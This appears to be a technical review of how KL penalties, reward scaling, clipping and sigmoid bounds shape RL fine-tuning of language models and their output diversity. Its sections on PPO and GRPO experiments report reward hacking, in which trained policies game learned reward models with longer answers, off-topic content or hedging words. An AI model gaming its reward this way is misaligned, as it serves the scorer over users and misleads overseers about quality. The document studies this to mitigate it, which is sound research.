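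Real training would rarely reach that point, because a group of sixteen samples will almost never include a one-in-a-million completion. Mroueh also trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems, with β = 0.1 and groups of sixteen. After one pass through the training data, average success on held-out problems rose from 21% to 37.5%, but it hardly changed on problems that the starting model never solved. This is far below the theory's prediction for that β, which is that repeated optimisation would end in near-certain success on almost any problem the starting model can sometimes solve.

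### The penalty in the training code

Mroueh's calculation uses the exact KL penalty, but training code can only estimate it from samples. The simplest estimate is log [π(y)/π₀(y)] for each sampled completion y. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the effect of this estimate depends on where the code puts it. Subtracting β times the estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. If the code instead adds this term to the loss and differentiates it, the term's gradient averages zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect, however large β is.

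The second arrangement was tested on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, at four values of β from 0.05 to 1. Training became unstable at two of these values for one model and at three for the other. A paper can therefore report a substantial β for a run that effectively had no KL penalty.

GRPO puts a different estimate in the loss. Vojnovic and Yun show that, at a policy where training comes to rest, this acts as a penalty on KL(π₀‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. The optimum is then no longer the tilted distribution. For a raw reward, GX-Chen and colleagues give it as

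π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the one-in-a-million example, this gives the rare completion 90% at β = 0.1 and 95% at β = 0.05, compared with 2.2% and 99.8% for the tilted distribution. The reversed divergence averages over what the reference model would write. It charges very little for making a rare completion common, but the charge grows without limit as the previously common completions approach zero.

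GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens this protection. For a question with two possible answers, Vojnovic and Yun find that in large groups the better answer ends up with a minimum probability that depends only on β. By their equations, this minimum is 1/(1 + β²) when each answer's reward is fixed. At β = 0.04 it is 99.8%, whether the better answer leads by 1 or by 0.01, and however rare that answer was in the reference model. They conclude that at such settings the result may mostly reflect the reward. Using the original KL divergence and dropping the division together restore the tilted distribution.

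### Variants without the division

Without the division, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. The success in the group of eight then has an advantage of 0.875 if its reward is 1 and 8.75 if its reward is 10, so the developer's choice of scale matters again.

Removing division by the standard deviation from an existing setup also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a trajectory planner in the same way as a language model, uses rewards between 0 and 1. Their standard deviation can't exceed one half, so dividing by it had at least doubled every advantage, and the developers had tuned β for these larger advantages. *Plan-R1* explains that simply removing the division would let the KL term dominate and suppress learning. It divides by a fixed constant instead, which keeps the rewards large relative to β but treats every group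 alike.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) gives a separate reason to drop the division. It studies a model that predicts the probability of an uncertain event and is rewarded according to how well the prediction matches the outcome. The division made GRPO overestimate the advantage of overconfident predictions, and this bias grew as the policy became more overconfident. Without the division, the advantage estimates were approximately unbiased and the predictions were well calibrated.

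The main argument for keeping the division is speed. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) treats it as an adaptive step size, which takes larger steps on prompts where the rewards vary little. If there is no KL penalty, this is a fair description for a single prompt, because multiplying the whole gradient by a positive number doesn't move the optimum. When the KL penalty is a separate term, the division scales only the reward's part of the gradient, which changes the optimum.

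A developer can avoid this by subtracting the KL estimate from the reward before GRPO divides. The division then multiplies the gradients of the reward and the penalty by the same factor, 1/√(p(1 − p)), so for any one prompt they keep the proportion that the developer chose. Multiplying the reward by ten again has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) counts this subtraction as an error because the factor on the penalty varies between prompts and during training, but the reward's gradient changes by the same factor.

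### Training without a KL penalty

Many recent training runs have no KL penalty. Dymetman cites researchers who consider the penalty unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning. With β = 0, the optimum does not depend on the reference model, and the reward's scale affects only how fast training moves. The degree of concentration then depends on when training stops. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) observe in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that developers rarely train models to convergence, so the policy usually stays fairly close to its starting point anyway.

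This correspondence is exact for the natural gradient. After time t, the log-ratio of two completions' probabilities equals its starting value plus t times their reward gap, which is the log-odds formula with β = 1/t. Stopping at t = 10 gives the same policy as training to the optimum with β = 0.1, and the one-in-a-million completion reaches a probability of one half at t ≈ 13.8. The ordinary gradient follows a different path, but stopping early also preserves alternatives that further training would remove.

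Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, compared runs with and without a KL penalty. They trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes, with a reward of 1 for any valid path. They then counted how many different correct paths it produced in 100 attempts at each pair of start and destination nodes. Without the penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the number of paths kept falling afterwards until it produced only one per pair. Accuracy on new pairs declined as the number of paths fell.

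With a KL penalty, the model kept many paths, but its training accuracy stayed below 100%. A stronger penalty preserved more paths and lowered accuracy further. The tilted distribution predicts the lower accuracy, since any positive β leaves some probability on invalid paths. It also explains why the penalty's usefulness depends on the starting model. The penalty prevents a valid step with low probability under the reference model from either disappearing or becoming very common, which helps when the reference model is already good and hurts when it is weak.

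## What does a ceiling on the reward change?

Under a KL penalty, a ceiling limits collapse only relative to β. Suppose every reward for a prompt lies between m and m + R, and let S be any set of completions, such as one particular text or all the texts that end at a wedding. At the optimum, the odds of S against everything else are the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over the completions in S, divided by the same sum over the completions outside it. No exponential in the first sum exceeds exp((m + R)/β), and none in the second is smaller than exp(m/β). Therefore

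odds of S at the optimum ≤ exp(R/β) × odds of S in the reference model.

The same inequality holds for the completions outside S, so the odds of S can't fall by more than that factor either. No tighter bound holds for every reward with range R. The one-in-a-million completion reached the limit exactly, because it had the highest possible reward and every other completion had the lowest.

For a reward between 0 and 1, the odds of a completion can grow by at most a factor of 2.7 at β = 1, 22,026 at β = 0.1, and 2.7 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.01.

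A bounded reward also limits the optimum's KL divergence from the reference model. *PoEM* (2026) uses Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, to show that the KL divergence between two tilted distributions is at most Δ²/(8β²), where Δ is the range of the difference between their rewards. Tilting by a constant reward leaves the reference model unchanged, so the optimum for a reward with range R has a KL divergence of at most R²/(8β²) from the reference. With R = 1 and β = 0.5, the limit is 0.5. Complete collapse onto a completion with reference probability p has a divergence of log(1/p), so this limit rules out complete collapse onto any completion with a reference probability below 61%. At β = 0.1 the limit is 12.5, which rules out very little.

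R has to be the range of the total reward for a completion. If a developer scores each step of an answer between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores, R grows with the number of steps. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives an example in which each step offers two actions, equally likely under the reference policy, that earn 1 and 0. The optimal policy makes a path of N rewarded actions (2p)ᴺ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, where p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)). At β = 1, that factor is 45 for ten steps and about 3 × 10¹⁶ for a hundred.

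Without an upper bound on the reward, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose the reference model writes n paragraphs with probability 1/2ⁿ and the reward is one point per paragraph. The weight of an n-paragraph text is then (exp(1/β)/2)ⁿ, which grows with n whenever β is below 1.44. The weights then add up to infinity, and the policy can always do better by writing more. Dymetman therefore assumes that the reward has an upper bound when defining the tilted distribution. In this example, any ceiling on the reward restores the optimum, as does a maximum length.

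### Clipping the reward at a fixed value

The table shows how hard clipping at two ceilings changes the optimum for four invented completions. At β = 0.5, each extra point of reward multiplies a completion's weight by about 7.4.

| Completion | Reward | Reference model | No ceiling | Ceiling of 4 | Ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.25% |
| B | 4 | 10% | 0.06% | 70.5% | 24.8% |
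| C | 3 | 30% | 0.02% | 28.6% | 74.5% |
| D | 0 | 59.9% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Without a ceiling, the policy collapses onto A, although A was the rarest completion in the reference model. A ceiling of 4 reduces A's probability to 0.7%. The exp(R/β) bound alone would allow up to 75%, since R/β is 8. A stays far below that because B now has the same reward and was a hundred times as common in the reference model. A ceiling limits a rare completion much more when the rewards of common completions are already at or near the ceiling.

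As β falls to zero, the optimum keeps only the completions with the highest clipped reward, in their reference proportions. With no ceiling, it keeps only A. With a ceiling of 4, A and B tie, but A gets 1% of the probability and B gets 99%, so the optimum collapses onto B instead of A. C gets nothing, although its reward is only one point lower. With a ceiling of 3, A, B and C tie and get 0.25%, 24.9% and 74.8%. If those three are the acceptable answers, this is the reference distribution filtered to keep only them, although a trained policy may still settle on one of the three.

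A ceiling of 12 would change nothing, because no completion scores that high. The effect of a ceiling between 4 and 10 depends on β. At β = 0.5, A's probability is 95.5% with a ceiling of 8 and 28% with a ceiling of 6. But A still has the highest reward in both cases, so its probability approaches 100% as β approaches zero. A ceiling of 0 makes all four completions tie, and the optimum is then the reference model.

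### When the ceiling hides real differences

Whether the ceiling helps depends on whether A's score of 10 is accurate. If it is, a ceiling of 4 lowers the average true reward at the optimum from 9.995 to 3.75. If the score is wrong and A is worthless, the same ceiling raises the average from 0.003 to 3.68. Lowering the ceiling from 4 to 3 also gives B and C the same clipped reward, so the policy gives C, the worse of the two, a higher probability than B because the reference model did.

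A mistaken reward does more damage when β is small. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) compares the optimum for the true reward with the optimum for an imperfect one, and bounds the mismatch by an average of terms of the form exp(reward difference/β). Clipping an accurate score introduces this kind of error. In the example, the true optimum would produce A about 140 times as often as the optimum under a ceiling of 4.

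Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that very high scores deserve little trust, because they can stop reflecting the quality of the response. Their other reason for bounding rewards concerns the training process rather than the optimum. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make this harder. The critic's errors then affect the advantages and can cause overly aggressive updates.

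One of the bounds they tested was a fixed ceiling of 5 on a learned reward. A fixed ceiling is hard to interpret, however, because most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer y to y′ is

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

This probability depends only on the differences between rewards for the same prompt. As Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, adding any constant to all of a prompt's rewards fits the preference data equally well, but it changes the result of any nonlinear transformation. A ceiling of 5 could therefore have no effect on one prompt, because every completion scores below it, yet remove the whole incentive to improve on another, because every completion scores above it.

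### Smooth bounds

Both papers remove the arbitrary constant by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Fu and colleagues then apply the sigmoid function σ, so the reward σ(r − r_ref) lies between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of that, log σ(r − r_ref), which can't rise above 0 but has no lower limit. The table shows how each transformation changes a one-point gap between two scores measured relative to the reference response.

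| Scores compared | Raw gap | Sigmoid gap | Log-sigmoid gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 and −5 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.380 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

If two completions score 5 and 6, the raw reward at β = 0.01 multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by e¹⁰⁰. The sigmoid reduces this factor to about 1.5. For scores of 0 and 1, however, the factor with the sigmoid is still about 10¹⁰. At this β, the sigmoid therefore preserves variety only among completions that all score well above the reference response, or all well below it.

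Unlike hard clipping, the sigmoid never makes two different scores equal, so the optimal policy still puts all its probability on the highest-scoring completion as β approaches zero. In the four-completion example, subtracting C's score of 3 before applying the sigmoid gives A, B, C and D rewards of 0.999, 0.731, 0.5 and 0.047. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy now gives D, the worst completion, a probability of 34%. At β = 0.1, D falls to 0.4%, while B has 69% and A has 10%. At β = 0.05, A rises to 67%.

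Changing the transformation without changing β therefore also changes the strength of the penalty relative to the reward. Wang and colleagues needed smaller KL coefficients with the log-sigmoid than with the raw reward to reach the same KL divergence. A comparison at a single β would mix the effects of the transformation's shape and its scale. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can widen the small gaps between saturated scores again, but it can't separate exact ties.

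The log-sigmoid reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good, meaning that people would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this probability is σ(r − r_ref). A natural training target is the reference model conditioned on the response being good, which multiplies each completion's reference probability by its probability of being good. With the log-sigmoid as the reward, the tilted distribution at β = 1 is exactly this target. A smaller β raises the probability of being good to the power 1/β, which favours the best responses more strongly.

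Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that beat the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, the raw reward multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by 10, while the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart. The protection weakens as β falls, but slowly in this case. At β = 0.01, the log-sigmoid multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

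The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so R can be arbitrarily large and the exp(R/β) bound gives no general guarantee. For completions that score at least as well as the reference response, rewards range only from −0.69 to 0, so training can change the odds between any two of them by a factor of at most 2^(1/β). Below the reference response, the log-sigmoid soon changes almost one-for-one with the raw reward. Suppose a completion with a starting probability of one in a million scores 5 above the reference response and everything else scores 20 below it. Even at β = 1, the optimum gives that completion a probability of 99.8% under the log-sigmoid, compared with less than three in a million under the sigmoid.

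That concentration is desirable if all the other completions are bad, but harmful if some are acceptable and merely score below the reference response, so the choice of reference matters a lot. If the reference scores too high, nearly every completion falls in the region where the transformation has no effect. Wang and colleagues warn that if it scores too low, the reward saturates while the responses are still poor. They suggest setting the reference score at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores by default.

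The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, which is useful when a developer adds several rewards together. Wang and colleagues compare two responses. The first beats the reference response 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while the second beats it 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same total. At β = 1, the log-sigmoid raises the probability of the first response relative to the second by a factor of 1.8, because an excellent score on one property can't make up for a poor score on the other.

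### Optimising the win probability

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) shows that a raw Bradley–Terry reward can make the KL penalty ineffective. If people always prefer y to y′, then σ(r(y) − r(y′)) must equal 1, so the reward gap must be infinite. The optimal policy depends on this gap divided by β, the KL penalty's coefficient, which is still infinite however large β is, so y′ has probability zero.

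People rarely agree so completely, but small datasets often make it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer y, three independent comparisons will all favour y 51% of the time. Fitting the reward to those three votes then gives an infinite gap.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this is a bigger problem for direct preference optimisation (DPO) than for ordinary RLHF. In RLHF, the reward model usually fits the votes imperfectly, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it lacks this accidental protection.

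Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), rewards a completion with its probability of beating a completion drawn at random from a comparison distribution μ, and keeps the usual KL penalty, with weight β. The reward lies between 0 and 1, so the odds of any completion can grow by a factor of at most exp(1/β). Fu and colleagues' sigmoid reward, averaged over several reference responses, estimates the same probability if those responses come from μ.

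Suppose two answers are equally likely under both the reference model and μ, and the first always beats the second. Half the time the first answer is compared with itself, which counts as a win probability of one half, and half the time it is compared with the second and wins. Its reward is therefore 3/4, and the second answer's is 1/4. The optimal policy gives the first answer a probability of σ(0.5/β).

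| Penalty | Bradley–Terry reward | Win probability as reward |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 100% | 62.2% |
| β = 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |

The penalty now works, although the policy is still close to collapse at β = 0.1. Using the win probability also makes the result less sensitive to sampling error. If the true preference for the first answer is 80%, the gap in win probability is 0.3, and the optimal policy at β = 1 produces that answer 57% of the time. Three unanimous votes for the first answer would raise its share to 62%. With the Bradley–Terry reward, the same votes would raise it from 80% to 100%.

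IPO doesn't need to estimate the reward separately. For each recorded pair, its loss is the squared difference between 1/(2β) and the change from the reference model in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. The loss is smallest when this change equals 1/(2β), which is finite, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the change increases.

### Later criticism of IPO

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, agree that IPO keeps its penalty working when every recorded preference is 0 or 1. But they prove that IPO still concentrates on a single answer as the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero. In a test with three answers whose ideal shares, based on people's preferences, were 60%, 30% and 10%, IPO with β = 0.00001 gave practically everything to the first. They prefer a method that approaches the ideal shares when the penalty is weak.

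They also prove that, under mild assumptions, neither IPO nor DPO can improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without making it worse where the reference model is already ideal. Moving the policy away from the reference can nearly always lower both losses further, even on prompts where the reference needs no improvement.

The limit on how far IPO moves the odds can also leave a mistake in place. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than 1/(2β) in log-odds, a policy with zero loss still favours it. At β = 0.1, a policy with zero loss has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by 148. If the rejected answer started out a thousand times as likely as the preferred one, it would still be nearly seven times as likely after training.

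A more basic objection is that the data may not determine the policy. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that the loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair, not the probability of either one. Suppose three answers are equally likely under the reference model, but people compare only the first two and always prefer the first. At β = 1, a policy that gives the three answers 62%, 38% and 0% minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them 0.62%, 0.38% and 99%, which has collapsed onto an answer nobody rated. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an appendix, and their proof of a unique optimum requires the comparisons to cover every answer the reference model can produce. The exp(1/β) bound therefore applies to IPO's objective but not necessarily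 to a policy trained on incomplete data.

Collecting new comparisons during training should help, since an answer with 99% of the probability would soon appear in them. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposes an online version of IPO that draws both answers from the current policy. The policy stops changing at a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred answer, each with its own KL penalty. With only two possible answers, this equilibrium is the same as the ordinary IPO optimum, because the gap between the two answers' rewards is the win probability minus one half, whatever the comparison distribution.

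With three or more answers, the comparison distribution can change the ranking. Suppose the first of three answers beats each of the others 51% of the time, and the second beats the third 99% of the time. If all three are equally common in the comparisons, the second has an average win probability of 0.66 and the first only 0.51, so IPO favours the second even though it loses to the first head to head. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that every fixed comparison distribution permits failures of this kind. They also show that when preferences follow a consistent order, drawing more comparisons from the top-ranked answers can make the policy more concentrated.

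Repeated training can cause collapse even when the reward is bounded. Developers sometimes use the policy from one round as the reference model for the next, and Chen and colleagues prove that such loops can end in collapse when the updates are aggressive and preferences are consistently ordered. In the two-answer case, each round adds 1/(2β) to the log-odds of the preferred answer. At β = 1, ten rounds raise its probability from 50% to 99.3%, the same result as a single round at β = 0.1.

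## What have experiments with clipped and bounded rewards found?

Developers first bounded rewards to make training easier, not to keep outputs varied. In 2015 DeepMind clipped the rewards of its Atari-playing agents to between −1 and 1 so that it could use the same learning rate for every game, even though scores differ widely between games. With clipped rewards, however, the agents couldn't distinguish large gains from small ones. In the first RLHF experiments, in 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind instead rescaled learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, because comparisons between outputs don't determine the reward's zero point.

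Most experiments with bounded rewards in language models have studied reward hacking, in which scores from the reward model keep rising while the policy's answers stop improving or get worse. Reward hacking differs from collapse onto a single output, although the same high scores can cause both.

### A comparison under PPO

Fu and colleagues compared such methods in detail. For their main experiments they used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, trained a reward model on the pairs, and then ran PPO for one epoch (one pass through the prompts). They recorded the average reward-model score and a win rate ten times during that epoch. The win rate is how often another model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the policy's answer to the supervised model's. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair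 in both orders, and a tie counted as half a win.

Fu and colleagues found that capping rewards at 5 lowered the policy's reward-model score and raised its win rate. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. They plot both results as curves without giving numbers. At β = 0.1, the policy scored about as high on the reward model as one trained with their own method, the centred sigmoid, but it won less often.

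They also compared the centred sigmoid with seven existing methods. Four of these transform the reward, and three change the reward model. Of those three, one averages the weights of several reward models, one discourages extreme scores, and one, from *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), discards the part of the score that tracks length. The table gives results on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark after one epoch of training. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the advantage that longer answers tend to have.

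| Reward used in PPO | Length-controlled win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| No PPO (supervised model) | 50% | 899 |
| Unshaped reward | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to the running mean ± one standard deviation | 0% | 3,096 |
| Running mean subtracted, then divided by the running standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Min-max scaling, from the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67% | 1,159 |
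| Log-sigmoid | 48% | 1,556 |
| Centred sigmoid | 71% | 1,207 |

Averaging reward models gave 61%, and the other two changes to the reward model gave 0%. The centred sigmoid beat min-max scaling by 3.8 points, or by 4.4 without the length adjustment. Both leads are slightly smaller than the five points Fu and colleagues claim in their abstract.

The near-zero results come from policies that trained for too long. When Fu and colleagues took the best checkpoint from each run instead of the last, all seven existing methods scored between 69% and 72%, and the unshaped reward scored 70.5%. Bounding the reward made the stopping point matter less but, as they acknowledge, didn't produce a better model. A developer who checks the win rate regularly and stops at the peak would lose little by leaving the reward unshaped. Over two epochs, the win rates for min-max scaling and averaged reward models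 fell, while the centred sigmoid's stayed high. In the revised paper, Fu and colleagues describe this as delaying reward hacking.

Bounding the reward wasn't enough to prevent reward hacking, because the shape of the function mattered too. The policy still hacked the reward when it was trained with another bounded function of the centred reward, one that rises slowly at first and steeply later. The reward model's errors at high scores may explain this. Its predicted chance of beating the reference response matched the actual win rate only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference response. The sigmoid flattens beyond that point, so the incentive to raise the score weakens as the scores become unreliable, whereas a function that is steepest near the top strengthens it.

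Centring the reward also mattered, but it wasn't enough without the bound. Subtracting the reference score without bounding the result did much worse than the centred sigmoid, and so did applying a sigmoid to the raw score. Using one reference response per prompt worked about as well as using ten.

### Fixed and moving bounds

Clipping to the running mean plus or minus one standard deviation failed where a ceiling of 5 helped, probably because bounds computed from running statistics rise as the policy's scores rise. If scores average 1 early in training, with a standard deviation of 2, the ceiling is 3. If the average later reaches 5 with the same spread, the ceiling is 7. Hacking began in several of these runs at a score of about 6, so by then the moving ceiling would reward the policy for going past that point, while a fixed ceiling of 5 would not.

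The moving ceiling also leaves most of the incentive in place at every stage. If the scores follow a bell curve and the running statistics keep up with them, only about a sixth of the samples are above the ceiling at any time, and most of the rest would still receive a larger reward for a higher score.

Fu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, so it is an inference. It fits their observation that the clipped and unshaped runs' scores passed the same threshold. A direct test would freeze the mean and standard deviation at their starting values and change nothing else.

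Min-max scaling also uses running statistics and did well for an epoch, so moving bounds can't be the whole explanation. The scale of the reward may account for the difference. Min-max scaling divides the gap between two rewards by the entire range seen so far, while clipping leaves gaps inside the bounds unchanged. If scores have ranged from −10 to 10, a one-point gap shrinks to 0.05, which has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by 20. Dividing by a standard deviation of 2 would only double the effective β, and the run that divided by the standard deviation failed.

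The centred sigmoid benefits from this too, because it shrinks every one-point gap to less than 0.25 and so raises the effective β at least fourfold. It had a higher win rate than the run with β = 0.1, which is some evidence that scale doesn't explain the whole benefit, but a convincing test would compare the two rewards across many values of β.

Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful or harmless, using PPO for 20,000 steps at each of several KL coefficients. For helpfulness, they estimated the reference score from 64 samples per prompt, and for harmlessness they used variations on "I can't answer that". At a given KL divergence from the starting model, the log-sigmoid gave a higher win rate than the raw reward, according to both a prompted PaLM 2 judge and a larger reward model that wasn't used to train the policy.

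That doesn't contradict the 48% that Fu and colleagues report for the same transformation, because they compared policies after equal amounts of training, whereas Wang and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. The log-sigmoid's best checkpoint in Fu and colleagues' experiment scored 72%, so the reward worked well before it eventually failed.

### The benefit under GRPO

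Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of bounded rewards to PPO's critic being easier to train. In their PPO runs, the critic's error was smaller and steadier with the centred sigmoid. GRPO has no critic, so if they are right, it should benefit less from bounded rewards.

The result mostly held in tests on a second preference dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. With Gemma2-2B, GRPO was stable whether or not the reward was bounded. Bounding the reward made the most difference with A2C, an older method that has a critic but no update clipping. Without shaping, the reward first rose from 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, then the reward dropped to 1.7 and the win rate ended at 40%. With the centred sigmoid, the win rate stayed near 74%.

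Results for the other models were mixed. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the win rate under GRPO fell from 68% to 52% with the unshaped reward and to 62% with the centred sigmoid. The same model showed no clear hacking under A2C, even though A2C has a critic. With Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, GRPO did slightly better without the sigmoid (84%) than with it (81%). Problems with the critic may explain the worst failures, but not the hacking under GRPO, which has no critic.

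Fu and colleagues point out that GRPO's normalisation also cancels min-max scaling. Only a nonlinear transformation of the reward, such as a sigmoid or a ceiling, can therefore change GRPO's advantages.

### Choosing the threshold

A fixed bound doesn't drift during training, but researchers have to choose its value. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues clipped a learned reward to between −c and c, and varied c along with the update-clipping limit, β and other settings. They compared policies at equal response lengths because longer answers are a common sign of reward hacking. A well-chosen c improved PPO's results at lengths close to the supervised model's. With ReMax, a simpler method without a critic, c = 1 could hinder learning by removing the incentive to find better answers. Once they clipped the reward, changing β made little difference. They conclude that reward clipping needs careful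 tuning.

For some prompts, no ceiling can give all the correct answers equal rewards without rewarding a wrong answer just as highly. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, to score several answers to a prompt asking for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, scored −1.3. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles and is an equally correct answer, scored −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, scored −18.8. A ceiling low enough to make Djokovic and Farah tie would make Sock tie with them. A ceiling of −10 would keep Sock below Djokovic but leave Farah more than nine points behind Djokovic too, and at β = 0.05 the optimal policy would almost never name Farah.

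The same researchers tested clipping on a reward with a known flaw. They trained a reward model on pairs of answers, most of which favoured following instructions correctly, while the rest favoured hedging words such as "possibly". They then used it to tune Llama 3.1 8B. Clipping the 20% of rewards in the tails worked well when 10% of the pairs favoured hedging, but they called it "disastrous" when 20% of the pairs did. They suggest that clipping sacrificed the reward for correct answers when hedging carried more weight. Clipping the tails also leaves differences between rewards in the middle unchanged, including any that come only from hedging.

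Lower limits on rewards have received less attention. *LongR* (2026) reports a test on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward that was capped at 1 but had no lower limit. Adding a lower limit of −1 raised the model's score on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, from 36.2% to 37.0%. Scores on all five subsets of the benchmark rose, by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The small gain suggests that extreme negative rewards weren't doing much harm.

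### Evidence on variety

These experiments measure answer quality and reward hacking. None reports the share of samples that fall on one output, so they can't show whether a ceiling prevents collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes this as a general problem in RLHF, where the reward improves, the KL divergence settles and each output scores well, but the loss of variety shows up only across many outputs.

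A very low win rate doesn't prove collapse either. When a user asked for a price comparison between trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, one of Fu and colleagues' hacked policies wrote at length about Caribbean beaches and resorts without comparing prices. The policy could have written many different answers with that same flaw. Fu and colleagues use the term "reward collapse" for a sudden fall in the reward itself, like the drop from 5.5 to 1.7 under A2C, whereas a policy that settles on one high-scoring completion keeps its high reward.

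The bounds in these experiments are also loose enough to allow collapse. At β = 0.01, the lower of the two values that Fu and colleagues compared, the exp(R/β) limit for a reward between 0 and 1 is exp(100), which rules out almost nothing. A bound that discourages reward hacking can therefore still be far too loose to guarantee varied outputs.

A search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varies a reward ceiling for a language model tuned by reinforcement learning and reports the diversity of its outputs. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) is partly relevant because it compares models trained from the same base with different rewards. The model trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and the one trained on code kept 88%. However, those rewards measure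 different things, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of a ceiling.

The nearest direct test is on images. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) examines DAS, a method that uses a reward to steer an image model while it generates, without retraining it. Capping the reward at 1.19 roughly quadrupled the diversity of the images for a prompt, from 0.016 to 0.066 on DreamSim, a measure of how different images look. It didn't significantly change the share of images that met the reward target. SatisDive, a method with an explicit diversity penalty, reached 0.658 on the same prompts. The cap gives all images that score above 1.19 the same reward, but it doesn't reward making them different from each other.

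## Why can a model trained on a bounded reward still collapse?

A trained model can collapse even when every good answer earns the same reward. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues show this with a simple task. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. A correctly formatted "1" or "2" earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model with an ordinary KL penalty across a range of β values and several random seeds.

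Most runs reached an average reward close to 1. But all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two answers, usually "1", which the base model already favoured. A ceiling on the reward couldn't have helped, because the two correct answers already earned the same reward. The model could learn to give both answers, since many runs with a modified reward, discussed later, gave them about equally often.

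Collapse among tied answers can result from the reference model's own odds, the way training treats ties, limits on what a model can represent, or update clipping.

### Ties keep the reference model's odds

The log-odds formula implies that the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between completions with equal reward. If the reference model answers "1" in 99 of every 100 correctly formatted replies, the optimal policy does too, whether the penalty is strong or weak. GX-Chen and colleagues note that this also holds when the penalty uses the reversed KL divergence. In their simulation with 100 possible outputs, after 3,000 updates, the policy never favoured a correct answer that was rare in the reference model over an equally correct one that was common.

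For rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman works out how quickly the optimal policy approaches the filtered reference as β falls. If a share A of the reference model's outputs is valid, the total variation distance between the optimal policy and the filtered reference (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is

(1 − A) / (1 − A + A exp(1/β)).

The optimal policy still assigns the same probability to invalid outputs. With A = 0.35, that probability is 1.2% at β = 0.2 and less than 0.01% at β = 0.1.

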